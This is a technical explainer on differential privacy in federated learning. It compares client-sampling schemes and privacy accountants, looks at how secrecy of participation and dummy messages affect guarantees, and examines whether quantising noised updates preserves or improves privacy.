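When σ = 0.1, far below its value in the running example, a client who joins ten rounds has a first term of 500, a second term that varies by about 32 in either direction, and, under random allocation, a third term of −54. Under Poisson sampling, a client may join 20 rounds, which raises the first term to 1,000. A 20-round schedule is less likely than a ten-round one, but this lowers the third term by only 46. Fixing the number of rounds prevents clients from joining too many, and choosing uniformly among the possible schedules then makes the third term as low as it can be for everyone. A more rigid scheme, such as one round in every block of 100, allows fewer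 schedules and does slightly worse.

When σ is very large, the leading term depends only on how likely the client is to take part in each round. It is smallest when the client is equally likely to take part in every round, as in both Poisson sampling and random allocation. Random allocation has a smaller next term, again because the number of rounds the client joins doesn't vary, but the difference vanishes as the noise grows.

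Both results concern limits, but real training runs use a σ somewhere in between, where Dong and Özgür have numerical evidence but no theorem. They computed the required noise for more than 60 combinations of settings taken from published work. The largest reduction relative to Poisson sampling was 9.6%, from σ = 0.560 to 0.506, for a run of 176 rounds with k = 3 and ε = 8. One combination has the same T, k and δ as the running example, with a target ε of 1.26. It needs σ = 1.22 under Poisson sampling and 1.18 under random allocation, about 3% less. In the noisiest settings the reduction disappears, and the certified σ for random allocation is sometimes up to 0.9% higher than for Poisson sampling, because the calculation has a statistical margin of error.

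So at ordinary noise levels, some other scheme might still beat random allocation. The comparison also excludes schemes in which clients' schedules depend on one another, such as shuffling. Dong and Özgür did not train models to check accuracy. They relied on earlier findings that the two schemes perform alike at equal noise.

### Accounting for random allocation

The advantage appears only with a tight privacy accountant. In the combination just described, a Rényi analysis requires σ = 2.09, so a designer using it would conclude that random allocation is much worse than Poisson sampling. Under random allocation, a client that has used up its ten rounds can't appear again, so the rounds are not independent and the usual rule of adding losses round by round doesn't apply.

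Dong and Özgür estimate δ by simulation. For each simulated run with outputs y₁, …, y_T, they need the likelihood ratio averaged over all possible schedules, of which there are about 2.6 × 10²³ for ten rounds out of 1,000. They avoid listing them by working backwards through the rounds. Let w_t = exp((2y_t − 1)/(2σ²)) be the likelihood ratio for round t alone, and let F(t, r) be the total over all ways to place r participations in rounds t to T. The client either skips round t or joins it, so

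$$F(t,r) = F(t+1,r) + w_t\,F(t+1,r-1).$$

This takes about Tk steps, or 10,000 in the example. A quicker upper bound, the average of the w's raised to the power k, is used first to discard almost all simulated runs because they can't contribute to δ. Finding the noise level for one configuration took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on ordinary processors. The certified version adds the chance of a statistical error to δ, because a simulated estimate alone isn't a guarantee.

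Feldman and Shenfeld compute a privacy loss distribution instead. When a client joins one round out of T, the likelihood ratio of the whole run is the average of the ratios for the separate rounds, so the accountant must add ratios, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms. The standard Fourier method needs an evenly spaced grid, but the ratios range from nearly zero to very large, so a single grid would be impractically large. They use a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles, and apply the Fourier transform within each evenly spaced section.

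In one demanding application, their previous method typically needed more than an hour on a single processor core for an accurate answer. The new method computed the distribution for a single allocation in 0.012 seconds and lowered the bound on ε from 0.985 to 0.92. An accountant can combine this distribution with those of other releases, but it can't do this with a simulation of one (ε, δ) pair.

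For k above 1, the method splits the run into k blocks with one participation in each, which is valid but somewhat loose. Using the earlier version of this accountant, Dong and Özgür found that the looseness barely increased the required noise in the setting closest to the running example (σ = 1.19 instead of 1.18). In their worst setting, the accountant required 20.5% more noise than Poisson sampling.

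van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, give a formula that needs no program, for one participation per epoch. Its conditions require σ to be at least √(3/ln M), or 0.81 for 100 rounds, and even then it is conservative. At σ = 1 and a δ of 0.01, it asks for about 1.14 million rounds in the epoch, so it is of no use for a system the size of the running example. They also give a counterexample showing that shuffling has no comparable reduction to a single worst case, which helps explain why random allocation has usable accountants and shuffling still lacks one.

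As before, any amplification in the table below depends on keeping the draw secret.

| Scheme | What is random | Valid accounting | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | A coin flip for each client in each round | Rényi or privacy loss distribution | Batch sizes vary; needs random access to the data |
| Capped Poisson sampling | The same coin flips, then whom to drop from an overfull batch | Ganesh's mixture, or overflow probability added to δ | Some unused capacity; the guarantee depends on the number of clients |
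| Fixed-size batches, drawn afresh | Which clients fill each batch | Under add/remove, Poisson accounting with σ halved; under replacement, Rényi | Twice the noise for the same add/remove guarantee |
| Shuffling | The order of the clients | No tight method; treating the order as public is safe | Easiest to run, but with little or no provable amplification |
| Random allocation | Which k of the T rounds each client joins | Simulation by Dong and Özgür, or the accountant by Feldman and Shenfeld | Batch sizes vary; clients must be available in the rounds they drew |

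## Can a federated system keep its random choice of clients secret?

A federated system can usually hide its random choice of clients from people who download the model. Hiding it from the server is much harder, because the server receives the clients' messages. In the running example, ε after 1,000 rounds is about 1.8 against someone who doesn't know which rounds a phone joined, and about 18 against someone who knows that it joined ten particular rounds.

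This factor of ten is 1/√q. A client's privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds it joins (qT on average) if the draw is known, and with q√T if it is secret. Talwar and colleagues give similar figures for 2,500 rounds with q = 0.02, σ = 5.1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, where ε is 0.8 with a secret draw and 8.3 with a known one. They also report a larger drop, from about 100 to about 1, but the higher figure assumes each client joins all 2,500 rounds, although a typical client joins only 50, so secrecy itself accounts for a factor of about ten.

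Keeping the choice of clients secret does not reduce accuracy, because the training is the same either way. With secrecy, the same privacy budget covers about 1/q times as many training runs. In the deployments that Talwar and colleagues list, 1/q ranges from about 20 to 10,000.

### What each observer knows

The following table gives ε for the running example at δ = 0.00001. It assumes noise from 100 clients in every round. Where the observer knows who took part, the entries assume a client who joined ten rounds and use zero-out neighbours, because participation is not secret in that case.

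| Observer | Central noise | Local noise | Distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every model, but not who took part | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Sees every model and who took part | 18 | 1.2 | 18 |
| The server, which knows who took part | No finite ε | 18 | 18 |

Under central noise, the server receives the raw updates, so keeping the choice of clients secret would not protect anyone from it. Under local noise, the sum is ten times noisier, which protects clients very strongly from outsiders but makes the model less accurate. Hiding the choice from the server would help most under distributed noise, where the server receives only the noisy sum. The ε against the server would then fall from 18 towards 1.8.

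### Why the server can't simply draw 100 phones

*Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (Balle, Kairouz and colleagues, 2020) explains why a server can't use Poisson sampling for phones. Phones contact the server when they are ready, and by design the server can't contact a particular phone. It also may not know how many phones there are. A project with a fixed list of hospitals doesn't have this problem and could decide independently at random whether to include each one.

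Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that a phone can train models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, only when it meets local conditions, such as charging and having an unmetered network connection. The number of available phones therefore follows a daily pattern, and some phones disconnect before they finish training.

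These conditions can weaken the guarantee even if the system chooses fairly among the available phones. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 phones are available in any round, and a given phone is available in 100 of the 1,000 rounds. The system must choose one in ten available phones to get 100 participants. If an observer knows when this phone charges, the calculation uses q = 0.1 over 100 rounds. The simple Rényi conversion then gives an ε of about 8.9 instead of 2.5, although the phone still joins ten rounds on average.

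If observers don't know when a phone is available, that uncertainty could improve the privacy guarantee. Talwar and colleagues suggest modelling availability this way, but the improvement would then depend on an assumption about what observers know.

### Letting phones choose when to check in

The random check-in protocol moves the random choice to the phones. It divides training into m time slots. Each phone decides with probability p₀ to take part, picks one slot at random and checks in with the server during that slot. For each slot, the server chooses one phone that checked in, and that phone computes an update, adds noise and sends it. If no phone checked in, the server uses a dummy update made of noise.

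The phones have to trust the server, which sees who checks in, and outsiders must not be able to detect the communication. The guarantee is for people who see the models. If each message is ε₀-differentially private by itself, with δ = 0, the whole run has

$$\varepsilon = p_0(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\sqrt{\frac{2e^{\varepsilon_0}\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{p_0^2e^{\varepsilon_0}(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)^2}{2m}.$$

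The number of phones doesn't appear in the formula, so the server doesn't need to know it. With 1,000 slots, p₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, an ε₀ of 1 becomes 0.04 and 3 becomes 1.3, but 4 becomes 6.8, which is worse than no amplification. For Gaussian noise, the theorem uses 8ε₀ in place of ε₀, so in this setting it helps only if ε₀ is below about a quarter. The bound is therefore useful only if each message has a lot of noise.

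The protocol also wastes some slots. With 10,000 phones, these settings give an average of one check-in per slot, but about 37% of slots have none. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (2020) mentions reviewers' concerns that the method was not fully practical. One difficulty, according to Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021), is that to choose uniformly, phones may have to track how many rounds the server completes while they are available.

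Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins*, describe a system whose users have to trust only a shuffler, not the server. In each round, every phone decides at random whether to take part. Those that do send noised messages to the shuffler, which removes the senders' names and mixes the messages.

The server can still count the messages, so the usual formula for Poisson sampling doesn't apply. Liew and colleagues instead analyse each possible number of messages k separately and weight the results by their probabilities. If K is the random number of phones that take part, the Rényi bound for one round is

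$$\varepsilon(\alpha) \le \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k}\Pr[K=k]\;e^{(\alpha-1)\,D_{\alpha}(P_k\,\|\,Q_k)},$$

where P_k and Q_k are the distributions of the shuffled messages on two neighbouring datasets when exactly k phones take part. They use replacement neighbours, so both datasets have the same number of phones. According to Liew and colleagues, an earlier analysis was flawed because it overlooked both the dependence on k and the need for replacement.

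Shuffling produces a less accurate model than secure aggregation. The server reads every shuffled message, so each one needs substantial noise of its own, whereas secure aggregation lets each client add only part of the total noise.

### Sampling clients and then their records

A hospital may want to protect each patient's record instead of its whole dataset. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022) samples both clients and their records. In each round, a client takes part with probability q and then includes each of its records with probability r. It clips each record's gradient and sends the sum to the server, which adds Gaussian noise.

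In the two-stage sampling of Girgis and colleagues, a record can take part only when its client does. Suppose each client is sampled at rate q = 0.01, and each record of a sampled client at rate r = 0.1. If every record were instead sampled independently at rate qr = 0.001, the usual theorem would reduce an ε of 1 to 0.0017. But if the client's other records leave a recognisable trace in the sum, an observer can tell that the client took part. For that observer, the record's chance of being included rises to 0.1, and ε is 0.16.

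In Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz's theorem, the formula is still ε = ln(1 + qr(e^ε′ − 1)), where ε′ is the value before sampling, and this correlation affects only δ. When each client has few records, the guarantee is close to the one for independent sampling. When each has many, the output may reveal with high confidence which clients took part, but the guarantee is still better than with record sampling alone.

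Each client can calculate its own privacy loss without knowing how many others are available. But clients tell the server when they take part, so the server must be trustworthy and their communication with it must be hidden from outsiders. In *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the same two kinds of sampling with a model that is partly private to each client, and add noise only to the part that clients share.

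### Hiding the senders from the server

The simplest way to hide from the server which phones were chosen is for every phone to send a message in every round, with those not taking part sending zeros. In the running example, this would mean 10,000 messages per round instead of 100. Talwar and colleagues at Apple designed samplable anonymous aggregation to avoid the extra messages.

Each phone downloads a public recipe that specifies the sampling rate, the noise and the minimum number of messages B. The phone decides for itself at random whether to take part. If it does, it adds a share of the noise to its update and splits the result into two random-looking parts, one for each of two servers. Neither part reveals anything without the other. The servers do their arithmetic modulo a fixed number. For example, modulo 101, a phone could split 7 into 58 and 50, because their sum, 108, leaves a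 remainder of 7 when divided by 101.

The phone encrypts the two parts and sends them through a chain of relays that hides where they came from. An anonymous token proves that the message comes from a real device and stops a device from contributing twice. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the two servers combine their totals only if at least B messages have arrived.

The design assumes that at least one of the two servers is honest, the relays and tokens work as intended, and an attacker controls at most B/2 devices. Talwar and colleagues prove that the attacker then learns only the number of messages and the noisy sum over a random sample of honest clients. The calculation also covers maliciously chosen models, so clients don't need to trust the server's choice.

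An attacker could try to isolate one phone by filling the rest of a batch with fake messages, but the tokens make this harder. If half of the messages come from the attacker, half of the noise is no longer secret, and ε grows by a factor of about √2. If both servers collude, they can read the individual messages, leaving only the protection from sampling and shuffling.

### Why the number of messages matters

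In the running example, the count of messages typically varies by about 10 in either direction because of the other clients' coin flips, so the count by itself reveals almost nothing about one phone. But knowing the count changes what the noisy sum reveals.

Once the server knows how many phones are in the batch, Poisson sampling gives no more privacy than drawing a batch of that fixed size, where one phone joining means another is left out. The simple Rényi conversion then gives an ε of about 17 for the running example, instead of 2.5.

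Under distributed noise, someone who sees only the models may still be able to work out the number of messages. Each message includes its own share of the noise, so parameters that receive no update reveal this number, just as they do when a server divides by the true count.

In November 2026, Feldman and colleagues published a solution that adds a random number of dummy messages to each batch. A dummy contains a zero update with the usual share of noise, so after encryption and anonymous delivery it looks like any other message. The number of dummies is secret, but it is drawn from a public distribution that doesn't depend on the data.

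Suppose 99 other clients take part and the server counts 110 messages. If a particular phone took part, there were 10 dummies, and if it didn't, there were 11. The two batches differ only in that the phone's message replaces a dummy rather than another client's message, so the sum changes by at most 1. The count still reveals a little about whether the phone took part, because 10 and 11 dummies aren't equally likely. If each of the 10,000 phones sends a dummy with probability 0.001, the two probabilities are about 12.5% and 11.4%.

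The accountant handles the count and the sum together. Let C be the distribution of the number of dummies and C₊₁ the same distribution shifted up by one. Without sampling, the dominating pair for one round is

$$P = C_{+1}\times N(1,\sigma^2), \qquad Q = C\times N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Poisson sampling then replaces P with (1 − q)Q + qP, as before. The accounting assumes the total noise is the same in every round, which the system can ensure by cutting or padding every batch to a fixed size. The dummies also keep the sensitivity at 1 when the system drops messages from a full batch. The method also works with random allocation.

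Accounting for the noisy counts separately is not enough, because the counts and the sums depend on the same secret draw of clients, and the usual amplification theorem doesn't cover a sum once even a noisy count is public. Separate accounting would also require more dummies, because it wouldn't use the fact that a phone changes the count in only about 1% of rounds.

Feldman and colleagues tested the method with a million users and σ chosen to give ε = 1 at δ = 0.000001 without dummies. One setting had 5,000 rounds with about 1,000 clients each, and the other had 2,500 rounds with about 10,000 clients each. They drew the number of dummies from a negative binomial distribution, tuned to minimise ε. Once the expected number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, ε rose by less than 1%. This took about 32 dummies per round in the first setting and 100 in the second, or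 3% and 1% more messages.

If coin flips decide which dummy messages are sent, the number of dummies follows a binomial distribution. This protects privacy less for the same average number of messages, because the number varies less and a shift of one is easier to notice. In the running example, an average of ten such dummies per round would raise the order-2 Rényi privacy loss by about 16%.

In the basic version, phones must be online to send dummies even in rounds they don't join. Feldman and colleagues also analyse a version in which only participants send dummies. In the smaller setting, with at least as many dummies as before, this restriction changed ε by at most about 0.5% for the negative binomial. In the larger setting, it made almost no difference.

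The basic version protects a user whose data are deleted but whose phone keeps sending dummies. If the phone leaves, its dummies disappear from every round, and sampling doesn't reduce the resulting privacy loss. Feldman and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Training without a secret draw

A system doesn't need to keep its choice of clients secret if its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on sampling. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues designed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) to provide such a guarantee. It correlates the noise across rounds so that less noise accumulates in the model.

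The model after each round depends on the running total of updates. If every round has independent noise, the total after seven rounds contains seven noise terms. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of rounds, arranged in a binary tree. The total after seven rounds combines the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains only three noise terms.

A client who joins one round affects several blocks, so each block needs more noise than a single round would. In a run of 1,000 rounds, that client affects up to 11 blocks. To protect the client as well as σ = 1 does in one ordinary round, the noise in each block needs a standard deviation of √11 ≈ 3.3. But each running total combines at most nine blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise never exceeds about 10. With independent noise of σ = 1 in each round, it would reach about 32 after 1,000 rounds.

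DP-FTRL's privacy guarantee holds for any order of clients, even one that an attacker chooses. But it depends on how often each client takes part, which is easy to account for incorrectly. The first published version of the DP-FTRL paper miscalculated the sensitivity for clients who contribute several times to the same tree, and a later version corrected the error. In the paper's experiments, DP-FTRL did better than ordinary private training without amplification at every privacy level, and better than training with amplification when ε was large but not when it was small. With modestly more computation, it could match amplified training.

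Before Google adopted DP-FTRL for Gboard, it had trained a Gboard model with clipping and noise, but that model had no formal guarantee because the system couldn't sample phones uniformly. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with DP-FTRL, and every neural network that predicted the next word had a formal guarantee.

The system put a timer on each phone to limit how often it took part. When training the model for Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour timer kept a phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart. With about 4.2 million phones and 6,500 per round, no timer could have guaranteed a gap of more than about 647 rounds. With a population of one million, the largest possible guaranteed gap is fewer than 153 rounds, so strong privacy guarantees are difficult to reach in a run of 3,000 rounds.

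Large batches partly make up for the lack of amplification. Xu and colleagues found that 6,500 phones with a noise multiplier of 7 gave similar or slightly better accuracy than 500 phones with a multiplier of 0.54. Both settings add about the same amount of noise to the average update, but the larger batch gives much stronger privacy.

The final guarantees ranged from ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 2, where ρ means the Rényi privacy loss at every order α is at most ρα. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the simple conversion gives ε values of about 4 and 14. The guarantees hold against people who see the models, but not against the server. Even for the two models that also used secure aggregation, the server received the exact sum and then added the noise itself.

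*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes two forms of DP-FTRL then in use. Tree aggregation is easy to run but loses accuracy. Matrix factorisation chooses the correlations more efficiently, but it needs a lot of memory and a computationally heavy optimisation that depends on quantities that are hard to estimate in advance. The paper's method, BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), is about as easy to use as tree aggregation and nearly as accurate as matrix factorisation. McMahan, Xu and Zhang tested it on four language-model tasks in a production system.

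Correlated noise is hard to combine with distributed noise. To cancel part of an earlier round's noise, someone has to know what it was, but under distributed noise it came from phones that may no longer be available. Talwar and colleagues give this as a reason for relying on secret sampling instead.

By September 2026, Google had moved production training of Gboard models to trusted execution environments, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. These environments are isolated areas of a processor. Outsiders can check which program runs there, and the operator can't read its memory. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described them as mainly a tool for analytics, such as finding new words that people type, and model training as a promising possibility.

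In the new system, phones contribute data when they can, and the server-side program uses the data later, on a schedule chosen to give the best privacy guarantee. Device availability no longer affects that schedule. Google reports faster training and better accuracy than with the previous system, at a smaller ε that outsiders can verify. Such an isolated program could choose clients at random without revealing its choices to the operator, or it could space out each client's contributions and use correlated noise. In either case, clients must trust the hardware to keep the program's memory secret.

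## Is it safe to quantise an update after the noise is added?

It is safe to quantise an update after the noise is added if one party adds all the noise before the rounding and the rounding uses no other information about the data. The rounded vector is then a function of a private output, so by the post-processing theorem it has the same ε and δ guarantee as the unrounded vector. In the running example, ε after 1,000 rounds is 1.8 whether each number takes 32 bits or 4.

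Quantising also preserves the privacy gain from sampling, because the post-processing theorem applies to the output of a sampled round. Rounding doesn't hide which clients took part, so the sample still has to stay secret.

### Server noise, then a compressed broadcast

Under central noise, the privacy guarantee for the noisy sums also covers the rounded model. The server sends the model to about 100 clients in every round, and rounding each parameter from 32 bits to eight reduces a million-parameter model from 4 megabytes to 1 megabyte per client.

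The server can keep the full-precision model, or publish it alongside the rounded one, because the privacy accounting already covers an observer who sees every noisy sum. It can also fit the quantisation grid to the model, for example by giving each layer a range that just covers its parameters, since those parameters come from the noisy sums.

### Full local noise, then a compressed upload

Under local noise, each client adds all the noise to its update, then rounds it and sends it. Against the server, ε is still about 4.4 for one message and 18 for ten messages from the same client.

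The choice of grid affects accuracy. Suppose the grid has 16 levels spread evenly from −4 to 4, so each coordinate needs four bits. The client rounds each value at random to one of the two nearest levels, choosing the closer one more often, so that the rounding is correct on average. This raises the variance of each coordinate from 1 to about 1.05 and shrinks the upload from 4 megabytes to 0.5.

Values beyond the ends of the grid move to the nearest end, which is safe for privacy but can bias the average. Chaudhuri, Guo and Rabbat (2022) point out in *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* that adding more clients does not remove this bias. Clients whose true value is 1 would send 0.61 on average with a grid from −1 to 1, and 0.9996 with a grid from −4 to 4.

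Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SoteriaFL*, compare adding noise before compression with adding it afterwards, and choose to add it first. That order works with any privacy mechanism and any compressor, whereas compressing first requires specially designed noise that doesn't undo the savings. (Their guarantee protects one training record, not a whole client.)

One compressor sends a random selection of the coordinates and scales them up to keep the average correct. Sending a quarter of the coordinates cuts the upload to a quarter and leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, but it doubles the bound on the training error, measured by the squared length of the gradient.

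### What the rounding may depend on

A quantisation grid that depends on the raw data can leak information about that data. Suppose a phone sets the range of its grid to the largest coordinate of its raw update, then adds noise and rounds to 16 levels. If that coordinate is 0.3, the levels run from −0.3 to 0.3 and are 0.04 apart. Anyone who sees a few rounded values can work out the spacing and, from it, the 0.3, to which the phone added no noise. The phone can avoid this by using a range fixed in advance or by computing the range from the noised update.

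The same applies to choosing which coordinates to send. In a keyboard model, some parameters may change only if the user types a certain rare word. If the phone sends the coordinates that are largest in its raw update, their positions reveal that the user typed the word, however noisy the values are. The phone can safely choose the largest coordinates of the noised update instead.

Raw values also must not leave the phone by any other route. For example, an engineer might monitor compression quality by asking each phone to report how far its message is from its true update. If a phone with a single parameter sends the rounded value 2 and reports a distance of 1.6, its true update was 0.4 or 3.6. Clipping rules out 3.6, so the report reveals the true update. Leaking the noised value before rounding, however, does not affect the guarantee, because the privacy accounting does not depend on the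 rounding.

The message must also contain all the noise that the guarantee assumes. If each client adds only a tenth of it, the argument doesn't apply to the individual messages, and rounding them before they are summed needs a separate analysis.

### Storing the rounding error

Rounding to the nearest level can permanently lose small changes. If a coordinate of the update is 0.4 in every round and the levels are whole numbers, the client always sends 0 and the change never reaches the model. Error feedback solves this by storing what the rounding removed and adding it to the next update. The client then sends 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 over five rounds, which adds up to the correct total of 2.

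*Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020) gives the steps for a version without noise:

$$p_t = \eta g_t + e_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta_t = C(p_t), \qquad e_t = p_t - \Delta_t.$$

Here g_t is the gradient, η the learning rate, C compression followed by reconstruction, and e_t the stored error. Many variants exist. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) lists five for compression, as well as related methods that correct for clipping or normalisation.

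When the client adds noise, the privacy guarantee depends on how it computes the stored error. Let u_t be the clipped update, z_t the full local noise, m_t the rounded message and e_{t−1} the error stored in the previous round. In the safe version, the client rounds u_t + z_t + e_{t−1} to get m_t and stores the difference between the sum and m_t. Every message is then a function of the noised updates up to that round, so the bound on the total privacy loss from those updates also covers the messages.

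In the unsafe version, the client compares the message with the raw update, storing e_t = u_t + e_{t−1} − m_t. The stored error then includes the noise, and the client subtracts that noise in the next round. Leaving the rounding aside, the first two messages are

$$m_1 = u_1 + z_1, \qquad m_2 = u_2 - z_1 + z_2.$$

The two messages add up to u₁ + u₂ + z₂, so the first round's noise cancels. The sum of ten messages likewise contains only one round's noise. If all ten updates have length 1 and point the same way, their sum is 10 standard deviations from zero, compared with about 3.2 if the noise were independent. At δ = 0.00001, ε is at least 92 instead of 18.

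A client can still use an error computed from raw data if it adds that error to the update before clipping. Clipping then bounds the sum of the two, and fresh noise protects both.

SoteriaFL uses a related method called shifted compression. Each client keeps a reference vector and compresses only the difference between its noised gradient and that vector. It then uses only this compressed difference to move the reference vector towards the noised gradient, so the raw gradient never enters the stored state. In Li and colleagues' bounds, the communication needed under plain compression includes a term that grows with the square of the number of records per client, and shifted compression removes this term.

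Stored errors are probably less useful on phones that rarely take part. In the running example, a phone waits about 100 rounds on average between updates, so its stored error comes from an update to a much older model.

### Rounding before the noise

The post-processing argument does not apply if the client rounds before adding noise. Suppose a client's value is either 0.49 or 0.51, depending on what the user typed. The gap is 0.02, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 leaves the two cases one standard deviation apart. If the client first rounds to whole numbers, the values become 0 and 1. They are now 50 standard deviations apart, so the same noise does almost nothing to hide which value the client had.

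Rounding an update with many coordinates can push its length back above the clipping limit. For example, an update with a million coordinates of 0.001 has length 1. Random rounding to a grid with step 0.01 turns about a tenth of the coordinates into 0.01 and the rest into 0, which increases the length to about 3.2. Noise chosen for a length of 1 is then too small by a factor of about 3.2.

Wang, Jia and Song (2020), in *D2P-Fed*, allow for this effect. Each client clips its update, rounds it to a grid and then adds a share of discrete Gaussian noise, which takes values only on that grid. They calculate that, with √d + 1 grid levels for a model with d parameters, rounding can double the maximum length of an update. The largest distance between two possible updates then rises from two to four times the clipping bound, so keeping the same privacy guarantee requires twice as much noise.

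### The dispute over whether rounding harms privacy

Kim, Günlü and Schaefer (2022) conclude in *Effects of Quantization on Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* that rounding harms privacy even when it comes after Gaussian noise, and that it "requires a larger perturbation". In their experiments, the noise affected accuracy more than the rounding did, and their method did better than one based on discrete Gaussian noise with the same privacy and communication budgets.

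Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning*, disagree with that conclusion. They argue that earlier analyses treated the rounding error as a change to the update before noise is added, which increases the sensitivity but ignores how rounding affects the noise itself. They make the same criticism of D2P-Fed, which they wrongly describe as adding noise first. D2P-Fed rounds first, so the increase in sensitivity is real.

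The post-processing theorem shows that Kang and colleagues are right about rounding an update after noise is added. The privacy guarantee holds without extra noise, although a particular proof may need more.

They also computed the privacy loss of the rounded output directly. They took a single value between −0.5 and 0.5, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and rounded the result at random to one of k evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1. From the probability of each level, they calculated the Rényi divergence of order 1, which is the average privacy loss. Rounding reduced it from 0.5 at every k they tried, from 2 to 64, but by less as k increased. For two levels, their formulas give about 0.23.

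Gaussian noise has no finite ε when δ = 0, because extreme outputs can be arbitrarily strong evidence of which dataset produced them. Rounding the noisy update to levels within a limited range makes ε finite, and Kang and colleagues prove an upper bound on ε that increases with the number of levels.

Post-processing also explains why a coarser grid gives more privacy, at least when the finer grid contains it. For example, the five-level grid between −1 and 1 contains every level of the three-level grid. Rounding at random to five levels and then to three gives the same probabilities as rounding straight to three. The three-level output is therefore a processed version of the five-level output and can't reveal more.

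Kang and colleagues then tested whether rounding makes a trained model leak less. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 100 clients over 150 rounds. The noise had a variance of 0.03, which they report gives ε = 5 at δ = 0.00001 before rounding. An attacker tried to guess whether particular images had been in the training data. The attacker first trained 64 other models on 20,000 images each and recorded their typical error on images they had not seen. An unusually low error from the target model on an image suggested that it had trained on that image.

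The attack was less accurate against every model trained with rounding than against the one trained without it, and its accuracy fell as the number of rounding levels fell. The pattern was almost the same with other amounts of noise. But fewer rounding levels also made the classifier less accurate, and this attack is less effective against a model that has learned less from its training images. The experiment can't separate this effect from the privacy gain in each message.

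The test also covered only single images and the finished model, whereas the guarantee covers whole clients and every message. The attacker trained its comparison models centrally, so an attack that imitated the federated training more closely might have worked better. The failed attack is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack or justify claiming a smaller ε.

### When rounding improves the guarantee

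Processing improves a guarantee when it merges outputs that were stronger evidence for a client's presence with outputs that were weaker evidence. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms*, give general conditions for this. They compare what the processing step does to two different inputs, however far apart those are. If the probability of any result from one input is always at least 1 − γ times its probability from the other, then ε falls to

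$$\varepsilon' = \ln\bigl(1 + \gamma(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr),$$

which is the formula for sampling with γ in place of q. A weaker condition, under which the two output distributions may differ by at most γ in total variation, only multiplies δ by γ.

For example, suppose a private bit has ε = 1 and δ = 0, and we flip it with probability 1/4. The ratio of the probabilities is at least 1/3, so γ is 2/3 and the formula gives ε′ ≈ 0.76. The exact value is 0.47, so the general bound is quite loose even here.

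Ordinary rounding doesn't meet either condition with γ below 1. Inputs of −3 and 3 always land on different levels of a fine grid, so rounding keeps them fully distinguishable. Balle and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may be too strict for mechanisms that output real vectors. Even adding more noise doesn't always lower ε. If a number with sensitivity 1 already has Laplace noise of scale 1, adding the same amount again leaves ε at 1 when δ = 0, although it reduces the Rényi divergence at finite orders.

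A designer who wants to claim a gain from rounding therefore has to calculate it for the particular mechanism. The simplest case is a client with one value between −1 and 1 who adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and sends only the sign of the result. The two values that are easiest to tell apart are −1 and 1. The client sends a plus sign with probability 0.841 if its value is 1 and 0.159 if its value is −1. The ratio is 5.30, and the ratio for a minus sign is the same in reverse, so

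$$\varepsilon = \ln(0.841/0.159) \approx 1.67, \qquad \delta = 0.$$

For the unrounded output, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives the required δ. Ling, Shiu and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning*, state it for any sensitivity Δ, with Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve:

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right).$$

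With Δ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1.67, δ is about 0.39. Reducing δ to 0.00001 for the unrounded output requires an ε of about 10.

Sending only the sign hides how strong the evidence is. An unrounded output of 4 would make it almost certain that the client's value was 1, but it has the same sign as an output of 0.1. An observer with a 5% false positive rate therefore detects the value 1 only 27% of the time from the sign, compared with 64% from the unrounded output. However, an observer guessing between two equally likely values is right 84% of the time with either output, because the best guess from the unrounded output uses only its sign.

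Rounding a noised update can lower ε, but only against observers who never see the unrounded value. If the phone adds all the noise itself, it can delete that value and send one bit, so the smaller ε holds even against the server. A server that adds central noise and keeps a full-precision model can't claim the smaller ε for each round separately. Each broadcast is a rounded version of a running total, so detail that rounding removed in one round can affect a later broadcast. Error feedback causes the same problem because it is designed to send the missing detail later.

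When the client rounds each coordinate separately, the privacy loss depends on how the update is spread over the coordinates. The usual reduction to one dimension then no longer works, so the calculation also has to cover the whole vector.

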